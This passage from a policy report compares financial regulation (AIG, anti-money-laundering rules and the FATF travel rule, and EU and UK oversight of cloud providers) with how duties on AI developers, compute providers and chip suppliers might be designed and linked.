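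The Council's strongest power applies to companies rather than activities. It can recommend a rule on an activity to an existing regulator, which may decline if it explains why. If no regulator covers the activity, as was largely true of swaps before 2010, the Council can only suggest a new law to Congress. An activity-based approach therefore needs agencies that are willing and legally able to act.

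### Same activity, same risk, same rules

Dugan's principle is often shortened to "same activity, same risk, same rules". AIG is a strong argument for it, because the company sold something that worked like insurance without the reserves that insurance law would have required. The Commission concluded that insurance rules would have prevented AIG from taking such risks, because they would also have stopped it from selling protection to speculators or promising collateral.

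But the principle doesn't settle which sector's rules should apply, because either insurance or swap rules could have made AIG safer, and they treat collateral in opposite ways. The insurance rules that the Commission had in mind would have barred AIG from promising to hand over collateral, so it would not have faced the demands that exhausted its cash. The swap rules adopted after the crisis would have made AIG hand over collateral earlier and more often, which protects buyers from a seller that cannot pay.

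Regulators must also decide what counts as the same activity. AIG's swaps for European banks and its swaps on mortgage securities were legally the same kind of product, sold by the same unit. A rule based only on the type of contract would have treated them alike, even though by mid-September 2008 the swaps for European banks had required less than $500 million in collateral and those on mortgage securities had required many billions.

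The main objection to equal rules is that companies differ in ways that affect risk. A bank's depositors can withdraw their money immediately, whereas many life insurance customers would have to wait or pay a penalty, so an insurer can usually hold long-term investments more safely. Congress accepted this in December 2014, when it allowed the Federal Reserve to stop applying bank capital requirements to insurers under its supervision. It had also exempted airlines, farmers and other non-financial businesses from clearing the swaps they use to protect against price changes. Clearing would have required them to keep cash ready for collateral, even though their failure would rarely threaten the financial system.

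This objection supports different rules for different risks, but it is a much weaker defence of exemptions based on a company's label. AIG's life insurers were clearly insurers, yet their lending programme faced something close to a bank run. A rule about cash that customers can demand at short notice should have covered that programme, regardless of the company's label.

The principle of equal rules for each activity works best for duties attached to a transaction, such as reporting a swap or providing collateral for it. It is less suitable for deciding how much capital a whole company needs, because that depends on the company's other business and on how quickly its customers can leave. It would also not have revealed that AIG was betting on mortgages in two parts of the group at once. One supervisor needed to see both parts and be willing to act on what it saw.

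## Anti-money-laundering rules across banks, casinos and crypto firms

Anti-money-laundering rules give similar duties to any business that criminals might use to move money, including banks, casinos, law firms and crypto exchanges, whereas AIG's supervisors each watched one sector. The standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in Paris in 1989, at first to stop drug traffickers from using banks. The standard has created the widest system of linked duties in finance. Critics object that the system is expensive and seems to stop only a small share of criminal money.

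### Four duties for very different businesses

FATF's standard has four core duties. A firm must identify its customer and, if the customer is a company, the company's beneficial owners. It must monitor transactions for any that do not fit what it knows about the customer. It must keep records for at least five years. It must report suspicious transactions to a government financial intelligence unit, without telling the customer.

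In the US, a bank must identify each person who owns at least 25% of a company and one person who runs it, as Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) explains. The bank records their names, birth dates, addresses and identification numbers. If five people own a company equally, each owns 20%, so the bank needs to record only the person who runs it.

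FATF (2012) accepts that countries "cannot all take identical measures", so its Recommendations leave much of the method to national law. The duties also begin at different points for different businesses.

| Business | When it must check the customer |
|---|---|
| Bank | On opening an account, or for a one-off transaction above $15,000 |
| Casino | For financial transactions of $3,000 or more |
| Lawyer or accountant | When handling a client's property deal, money or company, but not when defending a client in court |
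| Crypto exchange | On opening an account, or for a one-off transaction above $1,000 |

Anti-money-laundering rules were extended beyond banks because criminals could use other businesses to get around the banks' checks. A launderer can buy casino chips with cash, play a little and leave with a cheque that looks like winnings. A lawyer can buy a house for a client through the law firm's account, so the seller's bank sees only the firm's name. FATF added casinos, lawyers, accountants and estate agents in 2003. It extended its standards to crypto in October 2018 and adopted detailed rules for crypto firms in June 2019.

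Lawyers have resisted anti-money-laundering rules most successfully, because reporting a client conflicts with their duty of confidentiality. Canada's Supreme Court struck down parts of the rules for lawyers in 2015, and McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada’s AML Report Card* (2026) lists lawyers' continued exclusion from the rules among the country's weaknesses.

### One payment through a bank and a crypto exchange

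Suppose a furniture importer in Germany wants to pay a supplier in Singapore €20,000 in stablecoins, crypto tokens tied to the value of a currency. The importer transfers the money from its bank to a crypto exchange in France, buys the tokens and sends them to the supplier's account at an exchange in Singapore.

The German bank checked the importer's owners when it opened the account and asked what payments to expect. If the importer said it would spend about €5,000 a month, the bank has a reason to ask about this transfer. The bank sends the importer's name and account number with the money.

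The French exchange has made its own checks on the importer, and can return the money if the name on the transfer differs from the name on its customer's account. But it has not seen the importer's earlier payments, so it depends on the bank to notice if the money doesn't fit the importer's business.

The next step needs a special rule because a blockchain (the shared record of crypto transfers) shows wallet addresses but no names. Under FATF's "travel rule", the French exchange must obtain details of the sender and recipient and pass them to the Singaporean exchange immediately and securely. The Singaporean exchange can then check that the named recipient is its customer and compare the sender's name with sanctions lists. It has had no dealings with the importer, so most of what it knows about the importer comes from the French exchange.

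Each of the three firms keeps its records and reports suspicions to the authorities in its own country. Secrecy rules usually stop it from telling the others, so the French exchange might continue to serve the importer after the German bank has reported it.

A mistake in the first check can also pass along the chain. If the importer is a shell company (one with no real business) and its owner on paper is a paid stand-in, the information sent to Singapore under the travel rule will name the stand-in's company, even though it arrives on time and in the correct format. Public records may not help the bank find the real owner. The US congressional watchdog GAO notes that the managers and officers named in American states' company filings may not be the beneficial owners.

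The US has reduced the information available for this check. In August 2026 the Treasury's financial intelligence unit, FinCEN, ended the requirement for American companies to report their owners to it, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). In November FinCEN proposed letting banks obtain ownership information from third parties if the customer certifies it. This would save banks work, but a dishonest customer could certify false information.

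A customer may also be acting for other people. In its July survey of crypto rules, FATF (2026) describes offshore exchanges that posed as ordinary individuals to open accounts at licensed exchanges, then passed their own customers' trades through those accounts. The licensed exchange had verified the account holder but did not know about the customers behind it, much as a data centre operator may not know whom its tenant serves.

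The importer could also send the tokens to an "unhosted" wallet, which the recipient controls without using an exchange. There would then be no second firm to receive the names or report a suspicion. Of the 66 jurisdictions that gave FATF a rating for the risk of direct transfers between such wallets, 58 rated the risk high.

### Compliance without a treaty

FATF relies first on peer review, as it cannot pass laws or fine anyone and its standard is not a treaty. Assessors grade a country's laws against FATF's 40 Recommendations and its results against 11 measures of effectiveness. For Canada's latest review, assessors from six member countries and a regional body spent three weeks there in November 2025 and held more than 80 sessions with about 700 people. Their 400-page report gave Canada three years to address twelve main recommendations.

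If a review finds serious weaknesses, FATF can put the country on its public "grey list", and the country commits to a plan with deadlines. Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) shows 22 places on the list in February 2026. The U.S. Treasury (2026) reports that FATF added two and removed two in June. FATF then removed four in October, which left 18. A separate "black list" contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks other countries to apply countermeasures against Iran and North Korea.

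National laws and foreign banks make these lists costly for the countries on them. British regulations, for example, require extra checks on business involving "high-risk third countries", and HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) tells firms when FATF's lists have changed. In the United States, by contrast, a grey listing does not by itself require extra checks on every customer connected to the country, though banks consider it when they assess risk, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

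Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP. The effect is hard to isolate because listed countries often have other problems that discourage investors, but even a much smaller loss would give a government a strong reason to act.

Côte d'Ivoire left the FATF grey list in October 2026 after two years. During that time it strengthened bank supervision, improved access to company ownership information and prosecuted more money-laundering cases, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

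The United States has responded more slowly to criticism. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) found serious gaps in company ownership information and in the supervision of non-financial professions. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to report their owners. FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the country's rating on ownership from "non-compliant" to "largely compliant". Two years later, FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from the reporting requirement.

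FATF published its next full review of the US on 1 December 2026. ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that lawyers, accountants and estate agents are still outside the full rules. The US has three years to correct its main weaknesses but is not on the grey list, partly because it scored well on nine of the 11 measures of effectiveness. Listing would probably put less pressure on the US than on other countries, because few foreign banks can do without dollars.

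### How many countries apply the crypto rules

In July 2026, FATF reported that 91 of 109 jurisdictions (83%) had passed laws implementing the travel rule, up from 73% a year earlier, but that fewer had acted on those laws.

| Step | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Assessed the risks from crypto | 124 of 145 |
| Passed a travel-rule law | 91 of 109 |
| Passed such a law and used it in supervision or enforcement | 36 of 91 |
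| Licensed or registered at least one crypto firm | 76 of 130 |
| Met or mostly met the standard for customer checks and related duties, including the travel rule, in a formal assessment | 43 of 149 |

The first four rows come from governments' own answers, which FATF did not verify. The last row comes from FATF's formal assessments and shows much worse results, although some assessments are several years old and the standard covers more than the travel rule. FATF also says in its summary that "almost half" of the jurisdictions with a travel-rule law have taken no action under it, but its detailed figures show 55 of 91, or 60%.

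Another 58 of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's network did not answer the survey, and FATF assumes that they have made no progress. The 91 with a travel-rule law make up 44% of the network. That figure understates how much of the crypto market the rule covers, because jurisdictions with important crypto sectors account for about 97% of the market, according to FATF's (2026) press release. Some of the others ban crypto firms and so have less use for the rule.

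A few jurisdictions without the rule can still undermine it. If the supplier's exchange is in a country that does not require it to receive names, the French exchange must refuse the payment or send it without a reliable check at the other end. Some offshore exchanges also sell to customers in countries where they have no licence, and tell those customers to hide their location with a virtual private network.

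About a third of jurisdictions with licensing rules now require some foreign crypto exchanges to get a licence if they serve local customers. This removes part of the advantage of moving abroad, but to enforce the rule a country must still find the exchange and have some power over it. Governments have pressured unlicensed exchanges by having their apps removed from app stores and restricting their access to local banks.

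Decentralised finance, in which software carries out trades without a conventional company as an intermediary, is harder to regulate. FATF's rules apply if someone controls the service, but 132 of 142 jurisdictions had not identified any such service on their territory, and only two had licensed or registered one.

Member countries of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) agreed in October to speed up reviews of places with important crypto sectors. FATF plans to publish results in June and October, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

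### How much criminal money the rules stop

In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. This is the best-known worldwide estimate, but it is old and uncertain.

The share recovered in the US appears to be similarly low. The US recovered more than $18 billion in criminal assets between 2021 and 2025, or about $3.6 billion a year. In 2015 the US Treasury estimated the proceeds of crime in the country at roughly $300 billion a year. If that amount had stayed the same, the recoveries would be about 1.2% of it. Customer checks didn't lead to all of these recoveries, because police find some assets in other ways.

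Blockchains make stolen money easier to trace but not necessarily easier to recover. North Korea stole $1.46 billion from the crypto exchange ByBit in 2025, and authorities had recovered only 3.8% by June that year, according to Comsure's *FATF urges more decisive global action to address illicit finance risks*. This was one unusually sophisticated theft, so it is weak evidence of the recovery rate for ordinary crime.

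Launderers also adapt. FATF describes a Cambodian financial group that laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. After a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group, the group launched its own stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze.

FATF's president, Giles Thomson, calls the American system robust, effective and in many respects a world leader. According to the evaluation, US authorities secured 6,441 convictions of individuals for money laundering in 2021–25 and returned nearly $5 billion to victims. Defenders of the rules add that seizure figures leave out the main benefit, which is that checks make laundering more expensive and deter some crime. That is plausible, since criminals pay others to launder their money, but nobody has reliably measured how much crime the checks prevent, and it cannot be worked out from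 convictions and seizures alone.

Thomson's other reply is that governments have not applied the rules properly. FATF's reviews support him, since FATF rated 84% of the outcomes it assessed in the least developed countries as having low effectiveness. But the ratings also suggest that the same system may not work everywhere, because these governments have few trained investigators and many other demands on their budgets. FATF now plans simpler assessments for them, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

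### Compliance costs, excess reports and refused customers

Most of the cost falls on businesses. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, estimated in 2024 that financial firms in the US and Canada spent $61 billion a year complying with financial-crime rules. The company benefits from drawing attention to such costs, and the figure covers sanctions checks as well as anti-money-laundering work. Even half that amount would be more than eight times what the US recovers each year.

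Public supervision costs much less. British supervisors spent about £57 million in 2024–25, according to *When the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) comes to the UK* by Moody's, another page from a company that sells compliance products. The supervisors reviewed about 8% of the firms they oversee, concentrating on the riskier ones. The National Crime Agency estimates that criminals launder more than £100 billion through or within the UK each year.

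The rules also encourage businesses to report too much. A bank may face a large fine for missing a suspicious payment but is usually not penalised for reporting a harmless one. The economist Előd Takáts called the result "crying wolf" and argued that higher fines can produce more reports but less useful information, because investigators struggle to find the important cases.

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 banks that filed more than 640,000 suspicious-activity reports in 2017. At the typical bank, about 4% led to a further inquiry from law enforcement. That figure may understate the reports' usefulness, because banks have an interest in making reporting look wasteful and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. Criminal investigators at the US tax agency say that in more than four-fifths of the cases they recommend for prosecution,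 a main suspect is named in a bank's suspicious-activity, cash or similar report. This shows that the records are widely available, but it doesn't measure how often they affected the outcome.

Some banks refuse customers to avoid the cost of checking them. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, which Somalis abroad used to send money to their families. The number of foreign banks that banks use to make international payments also fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Money-laundering rules were one cause, along with low profits and mergers. Honest customers who lose access to banks may turn to cash or unlicensed dealers, and the authorities are then less likely to see records of their payments.

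FATF replies that it never asked banks to drop whole groups of customers. It wants them to check high-risk customers thoroughly and use simpler checks where the risk is low. In 2025 it changed its standards to promote access to financial services (FATF, 2025), and in June 2026 it revised its sanctions standard to protect humanitarian payments (FATF, 2026). These changes address the criticism in the written standards, but a bank that earns $200 a year from a customer still has little reason to spend $500 proving that the customer is honest.

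### Complete records and missed crimes

A bank can file many of the required reports but leave out the most important fact, and an official who only counts the reports can miss the failure. In the United States, TD Bank processed more than $400 million for a laundering network without reporting its suspicions in time, and eventually paid about $3.1 billion in penalties. It had filed reports on the network's large cash deposits, but in 2024 it admitted that more than 500 of them did not name the man making the deposits.

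Fraud can succeed even when every bank identifies its customers correctly. Suppose a fraudster persuades a pensioner to send €20,000 to a student's bank account, which the student has agreed to lend to a gang for a fee. The pensioner's bank knows its customer, and the pensioner authorises the payment. The student's bank has checked a genuine passport, and both banks keep complete records.

Those records may lead the police to the student, but probably only after the money has gone. Thomson told reporters that in Thailand stolen money can leave the financial system three to five minutes after it leaves the victim's account, while victims take an average of 20 hours to realise what has happened. About 70% of scam victims never report the crime.

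US bank regulators have proposed focusing on "significant or systemic" failures in banks' controls instead of technical ones. This could free bank staff to investigate cases such as a sudden €20,000 payment in a student's account, which is a better warning sign than anything on the student's passport. But it would also make supervisors' job harder, because they would have to judge whether a bank is looking for the right risks.

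Linked duties allowed each firm handling the importer's payment to build on the previous firm's checks, across three countries and two industries. Firms can build on each other's checks in the same way when they handle a criminal's payment, without any of them noticing the crime. To prevent the harm, at least one firm must check what the customer is doing as well as who the customer is, and be able to stop the activity in time.

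## Financial rules extended to cloud providers

Financial supervisors in the EU and the UK now oversee some of the largest cloud companies, because so many banks run on their machines. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. The UK's regime for "critical third parties" began the same month but covered no company until July 2026. Under both, a bank remains responsible for the technology it buys, but its most important suppliers also have narrower duties and answer directly to a supervisor.

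### Why contracts were not enough

A bank's usual remedies against a poor supplier, such as complaining, claiming compensation or leaving, work badly against a large cloud company. Retail Banker International puts Amazon Web Services (AWS) at up to 30% of the global market, Microsoft at about 20% and Google at 13%, so a bank that wants to leave has few alternatives. According to the preamble to the EU's DORA, financial firms often struggled to negotiate terms that met their regulators' requirements, or to use audit rights already in their contracts.

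Better contracts would not remove the risk that banks share when they rely on the same cloud company, and no single bank can see that risk from its own contracts. Suppose ten banks use the same company and each decides that it could survive a day without it. Each may be right about itself, but an outage would stop all ten on the same day and leave their customers with nowhere else to go.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, had monitored banks' reliance on cloud providers since 2018, according to HM Treasury (2024). In 2021 the committee concluded that this reliance could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw the providers more directly.

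### What DORA requires of banks

DORA covers most kinds of financial firm, including insurers, investment firms and crypto companies. These firms must have plans for restoring service after a failure, and all but the smallest must test their important systems at least once a year. They must also keep a register of their contracts for information and communications technology (ICT). Under Article 28, a firm remains fully responsible for its legal duties even when a supplier does the work. Before signing a contract for an important function, the firm must consider whether it would rely too heavily on a supplier that is hard to replace.

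Article 30 sets compulsory contract terms. Every ICT contract must state where the supplier will provide the service and process data, and must let the bank recover its data if the supplier goes bankrupt. The supplier must also help during an incident, either free or at a price agreed in advance. Contracts for critical or important functions need further terms:

- measurable performance targets
- a duty to warn the bank of anything that could seriously affect the service
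- backup plans that the supplier tests
- rights of inspection and audit for the bank and its supervisor
- a transition period long enough for the bank to move elsewhere.

A small bank on its own could hardly persuade AWS to accept these terms. But since every financial firm in the EU must ask for them, a supplier that refuses risks losing the whole sector's business. In September 2026 the European Banking Authority published guidelines that apply similar contract rules to banks' other suppliers, as Legal 500's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026) describes.

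### How a supplier becomes critical

The registers of contracts also let supervisors see which suppliers many firms share. Three EU agencies, known together as the European Supervisory Authorities, use them to decide which suppliers are critical. One agency covers banking, one insurance and pensions, and one securities markets. DORA gives them four criteria:

- how much harm a large failure at the supplier would do to financial services
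- how important the firms that rely on it are
- how far those firms use it for critical or important functions
- how hard it would be to replace.

The supplier then has six weeks to respond to the agencies' assessment. The agencies published their first list of critical suppliers on 18 November 2025, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced. It names 19 suppliers, some of them very different from a typical cloud company.

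| Main business | Suppliers on the EU list |
|---|---|
| Cloud services and business software | AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |
| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |

The agencies cannot designate a technology company that serves only its own banking group, however much the group depends on it. Supervisors can still reach such a company through the banks that use it.

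### The lead overseer's powers

DORA gives each critical supplier a lead overseer, which is whichever of the three agencies is responsible for the largest share of assets among the supplier's financial customers. The lead overseer can demand information, inspect the supplier's premises and recommend changes to its security, its subcontracting or the terms it offers. The supplier pays for this oversight through fees.

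A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of $100 billion, the maximum would be about $2.7 million a day, or roughly $500 million in total.

This penalty does not apply to a supplier that cooperates with an inspection but rejects the overseer's recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow them or explain why it won't, and the overseer can publicise a refusal if it finds the explanation inadequate. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. They would probably hesitate to do this with one of the largest cloud companies, because moving many banks at once could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent.

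The overseer's power is also weaker outside the EU. A critical supplier based outside the EU must have an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation, or EU financial firms may no longer use it. But the overseer can inspect a data centre in Virginia only if the supplier consents and the US authorities do not object. In January 2026, risk managers were already questioning how much control EU supervisors would have over American cloud companies (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*).

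### The British version

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate as critical third parties, usually after a financial regulator recommends them. It can designate a supplier only if the supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties* describes a process of about six months, in which the supplier has half the time to put its case.

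The regulators finished their rules in November 2024, but the Treasury took another 20 months to designate any companies. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four, which came under the regime on 13 July 2026. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, bringing the total to nine. BlackRock is on the list because other financial institutions use its investment software, Aladdin.

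| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European agencies | The Treasury |
| Who oversees the supplier | One lead overseer | The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), jointly |
| What the supplier must do | Give information, allow inspections and respond to recommendations | Manage risks to its critical services, test them, assess itself and report major incidents |
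| Strongest measures | Daily penalties for obstruction; an order to banks to stop using the service | Limits or a ban on supplying financial firms |
| Suppliers designated | 19 (July 2026) | 9 (November 2026) |

The main difference is that British regulators can make rules that bind a supplier directly, whereas a lead overseer under DORA can only recommend how a supplier should manage its risks. The British regime also requires the supplier itself to report a major incident. DORA's reporting deadlines apply to the banks, although cloud companies in the EU must separately report incidents under the NIS2 Directive.

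The scope of oversight is narrow in both. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that designation is not the same as authorisation, which a bank needs before it can open. The British regulators look only at the resilience of the services a supplier provides to financial firms.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025, AWS services in northern Virginia began to fail at 7.48 am London time. Problems continued for more than 14 hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). The cause was a hidden fault in the automated system that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, an AWS database (InfoQ, 2025). Other software could no longer find the database, and several AWS services that relied on it failed too.

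Gerace (2025) reported in *UK govt pressed on safeguards for financial firms after Amazon server outage* that the outage disrupted more than 1,000 companies worldwide, including Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland. The three banks, which belong to the same group, took several hours to restore their services. In Australia, ANZ customers had trouble on and off for much of the day.

No supervisor was overseeing AWS under either regime at the time, though the EU agencies designated it four weeks later. Computer Weekly (2025) reported that Meg Hillier, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, wrote to ask the responsible minister why the Treasury had not used a power it had held since January.

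To prepare for an outage like this one, a bank in the EU must now list AWS in its register, know where the AWS services it depends on run, and test how it would cope without them. Finding out where they run can be difficult, because a bank whose own systems are all in Frankfurt may use another company's software that depends on Virginia. In the UK, AWS itself must also look for weaknesses in the services it provides to the financial sector and test whether it can recover them.

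During the outage, the bank has to restore its service and tell its supervisor. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) sets out DORA's deadlines. Suppose a German bank noticed the problem at 9 a.m. and classified it as major at 11 a.m. It would have to send a first notice by 3 p.m., four hours after classifying it. If it took longer to classify the problem, it would still have to send the notice within 24 hours of noticing it. In the UK, AWS would also have to keep the regulators and affected banks informed.

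If the German bank sent its first notice at 3 p.m. on Monday, a fuller report would be due by 3 p.m. on Thursday, and a final report on the cause within a month after that. The bank can't explain a fault inside AWS's address system without AWS's help, which the compulsory contract term on assistance requires AWS to give. AWS already promises to publish a summary after its largest outages, but this is voluntary and AWS decides what to include. A supervisor with a right to information can ask for details the summary leaves out.

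These duties might not have prevented the outage. AWS's own engineers had missed the fault, and a financial supervisor is unlikely to know the system better than they do. The rules are more likely to help by making banks find out, before an outage, that they depend on AWS's Virginia data centres.

### The first results

Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major ICT incidents in 2025, and suppliers or other outside companies caused 29% of them, according to the European Supervisory Authorities. Almost 60% of the incidents affected fewer than 1,000 customers or none. The agencies attribute the peaks in monthly reports to events such as the failure of the eurozone's main payment system in February and the Spanish and Portuguese blackout in April. They do not mention the AWS outage, so it probably affected financial firms in the EU less than British ones.

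The figures are rough. One failure at a shared supplier can produce dozens of reports, because each affected firm has to file its own unless the supplier files for all of them. Some firms entered dates where the form asked for sums of money. The agencies also left out about 15% of incidents because the final reports had not arrived in time. The agencies plan to link the incident reports to the registers of contracts, which would make it easier to trace incidents to the suppliers on the critical list. This link would provide much of the system's value, but it was still missing after the first year.

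Designated suppliers have said little against the rules in public. Google Cloud supported the British regime but said its success would depend on "effective implementation and meaningful industry engagement". Bloomberg, which is on both lists, wants a "coherent global approach". Companies on both lists have reason to worry about answering the same questions in different formats for different supervisors.

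British regulators have partly addressed this concern by signing an agreement with their EU counterparts to share information and coordinate oversight. The Treasury also says it consulted suppliers before designating them and expects to designate only a few. Members of Parliament, by contrast, have pressed for faster and wider designation. Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) reports that the Treasury Committee recommended earlier in the year designating AI providers as well as cloud companies.

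Neither regime makes banks less dependent on a few foreign suppliers. In autumn 2026 the three EU agencies warned that reliance on technology companies outside Europe could worsen a geopolitical crisis or an outage, as reported in Politis' *Χρηματοπιστωτικό σύστημα* (2026).

### Cloud companies that also train frontier models

All four cloud companies that the UK designated in July host OpenAI or Anthropic. Their financial supervisors can ask whether a bank's payments would continue if a data centre were lost, but the rules give them no reason to ask what another customer is training there. If a developer used 10^26 operations to train a model with dangerous capabilities, and the banks' services kept running, neither regime would require anyone to report it.

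Supervisors also choose suppliers by how much banks depend on them, not by how much computing power they have. CoreWeave, which rents large numbers of chips to OpenAI, is on neither list. Bloomberg is on both, although banks rely on it for data and trading software.

Designating AI developers, as the Treasury Committee suggested, would not by itself turn these financial rules into rules on model safety. If many banks used the same model to detect fraud, financial regulators would want the developer to keep it available. A safety regulator might want the developer, or the cloud company hosting the model, to be able to switch it off at once. A company subject to both duties would need to know which took priority, and the banks would need a way to detect fraud without the model.

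## Where the comparison with finance holds and where it fails

Financial regulators have tried identical duties, equivalent outcomes and linked duties, and economists have measured some of the results. This experience is useful for AI only if companies can exploit gaps between AI rules as banks exploited gaps between financial rules. The table compares the four AI cases with the four from finance.

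| Case | Who has duties | Kind of harmonisation | Unit | Who enforces | Where activity moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, California, New York and Illinois laws | Developers | Similar duties in each place | Total training operations; revenue in the three states | EU AI Office; state attorneys general | No clear evidence yet |
| Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 | Developers, cluster owners or operators, cloud companies | Partly linked duties | Total operations; operations per second | Commerce Department; California's attorney general | Unknown, as neither took full effect |
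| US rule of November 2026 | Chip suppliers, foreign data centres | Linked duties | Aggregate TPP | BIS | To rented chips in Southeast Asia, before the rule |
| White House Accord | Six companies, for their own models | Identical voluntary promises | None | No one directly | No evidence |
| Basel capital rules | Banks | Identical minimum | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | National bank supervisors | Foreign branches, conduits, non-bank lenders |
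| AIG and later reforms | Each sector separately; later, most dealers in swaps | Little before 2008; then similar duties at home and equivalence abroad | Reserves, capital and collateral, in money | Sector supervisors | A financial unit outside bank and insurance rules |
| Anti-money-laundering rules | Banks, casinos, crypto firms and others | Linked duties | Value of a payment; share of ownership | National authorities, with FATF reviews | Offshore exchanges, private wallets |
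| Cloud rules for finance | Financial firms and their critical suppliers | Linked duties | None; supervisors judge how far firms depend on a supplier | Financial supervisors | No clear evidence |

In three of the finance cases, activity moved to firms that could do the same work under a lighter rule. For example, a foreign bank's London branch could lend to the same British company, and an offshore exchange could move the same tokens.

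Among the AI cases, only export controls have produced a visible response. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes how companies that could not buy advanced chips rented computing capacity abroad instead. Most of the other rules are new or voluntary, or never took full effect, so the lack of a visible response to them does not show that developers will stay where they are.

### Substitutes in finance, a sequence in AI

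A bank that has lent $100 million can keep the risk that the borrower defaults or pay an insurer to take it. The possible loss is the same either way. If regulators require the insurer to hold less capital against that loss, the risk will tend to move to the insurer, so it makes sense to give both companies similar rules.

Developers, compute providers and chip suppliers can't replace one another in this way, because they do different jobs and a training run needs all three. A developer that dislikes California's law gains nothing by asking Nvidia to train the model, since Nvidia would then be the developer and the law would apply to it. Legally requiring a chip supplier to write the same safety framework as its customer wouldn't make a run safer either.

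A gap in the rules therefore has a different effect in AI than in finance, where one lightly regulated lender can undo part of a strict rule for everyone else. Every large AI run involves a developer, a compute provider and a chip supplier, so a missing rule for chip suppliers doesn't release the developer from its own duties. A single check could be enough if the company making it had the necessary information and a reason to act.

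No layer currently both knows enough about a risk and has little reason to understate it. The developer knows the most but has the strongest reason to understate the risk, while the chip supplier knows little after delivery. The main reason to link duties across layers is therefore to check one company's account against another's. This is a more modest argument than the one for equal rules in finance, where risk moves between firms.

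Within a single layer, the comparison with finance is much closer. A customer can replace one cloud company with another, and a data centre in one country can replace one in another. If only one provider has to report its large customers, a developer can choose a different one. Identical duties make sense here for the same reason they do between banks.

A developer can also take over a compute provider's job by building its own data centre. Banks did something similar when they set up conduits. In both cases, the remedy is to apply the duty to the activity, whether or not there is an outside customer.

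Developers and cloud companies do share one risk, the theft of model weights. A developer's weights are usually on a cloud company's machines, and thieves could take them through a weakness at either company. "Same risk, same rules" is therefore a good principle for protecting weights and reporting their theft, though it is a poor one for testing models.

### Which financial rules are the closest model

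Anti-money-laundering rules suit a sequence of firms, because each firm handling a payment checks its own customer and passes information to the next. Heim and colleagues cite these rules as a precedent for compute providers, along with laws that make telecommunications companies keep records of their customers' activities. They also note that cloud companies already have some duties of this kind, such as detecting and reporting child sexual abuse material.

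An AI regulator could adapt the travel rule, which requires information to accompany a payment. When a developer notified the regulator of a training run, it would receive a reference number that it had to give to every compute provider it used. Each provider would report its share of the work under that number. The regulator could then see that work split between two clouds belonged to one run, and could spot large customers without a number.

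The facts to check are different, though. Money launderers hide their identities, whereas Amazon already knows who Anthropic is. Checking a famous developer's identity would add almost nothing unless the provider also recorded the size of the run and whether the regulator knew about it. Identity checks matter more when an unknown company orders 30,000 chips.

The number of customers to monitor also differs. Banks look for a few criminals among millions of customers and send the authorities many useless reports. A compute provider might have only a handful of customers able to train a frontier model, so its staff could ask the customer to explain an unusual job before reporting it.

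The cloud rules for banks add direct supervision of suppliers that customers cannot control, but the bank remains responsible for its own services. An AI law could similarly keep the developer responsible for its model while requiring the cloud company to answer a regulator's questions. A register of large compute contracts, like the register EU banks keep, would help a regulator add up a developer's capacity across providers.

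But the cloud rules exist to keep services running, while a safety regulator may need to shut one down. The cloud rules are also less proven than the money-laundering rules. Supervisors designated the first suppliers for direct oversight only in November 2025, so it is too soon to know whether that oversight prevents failures.

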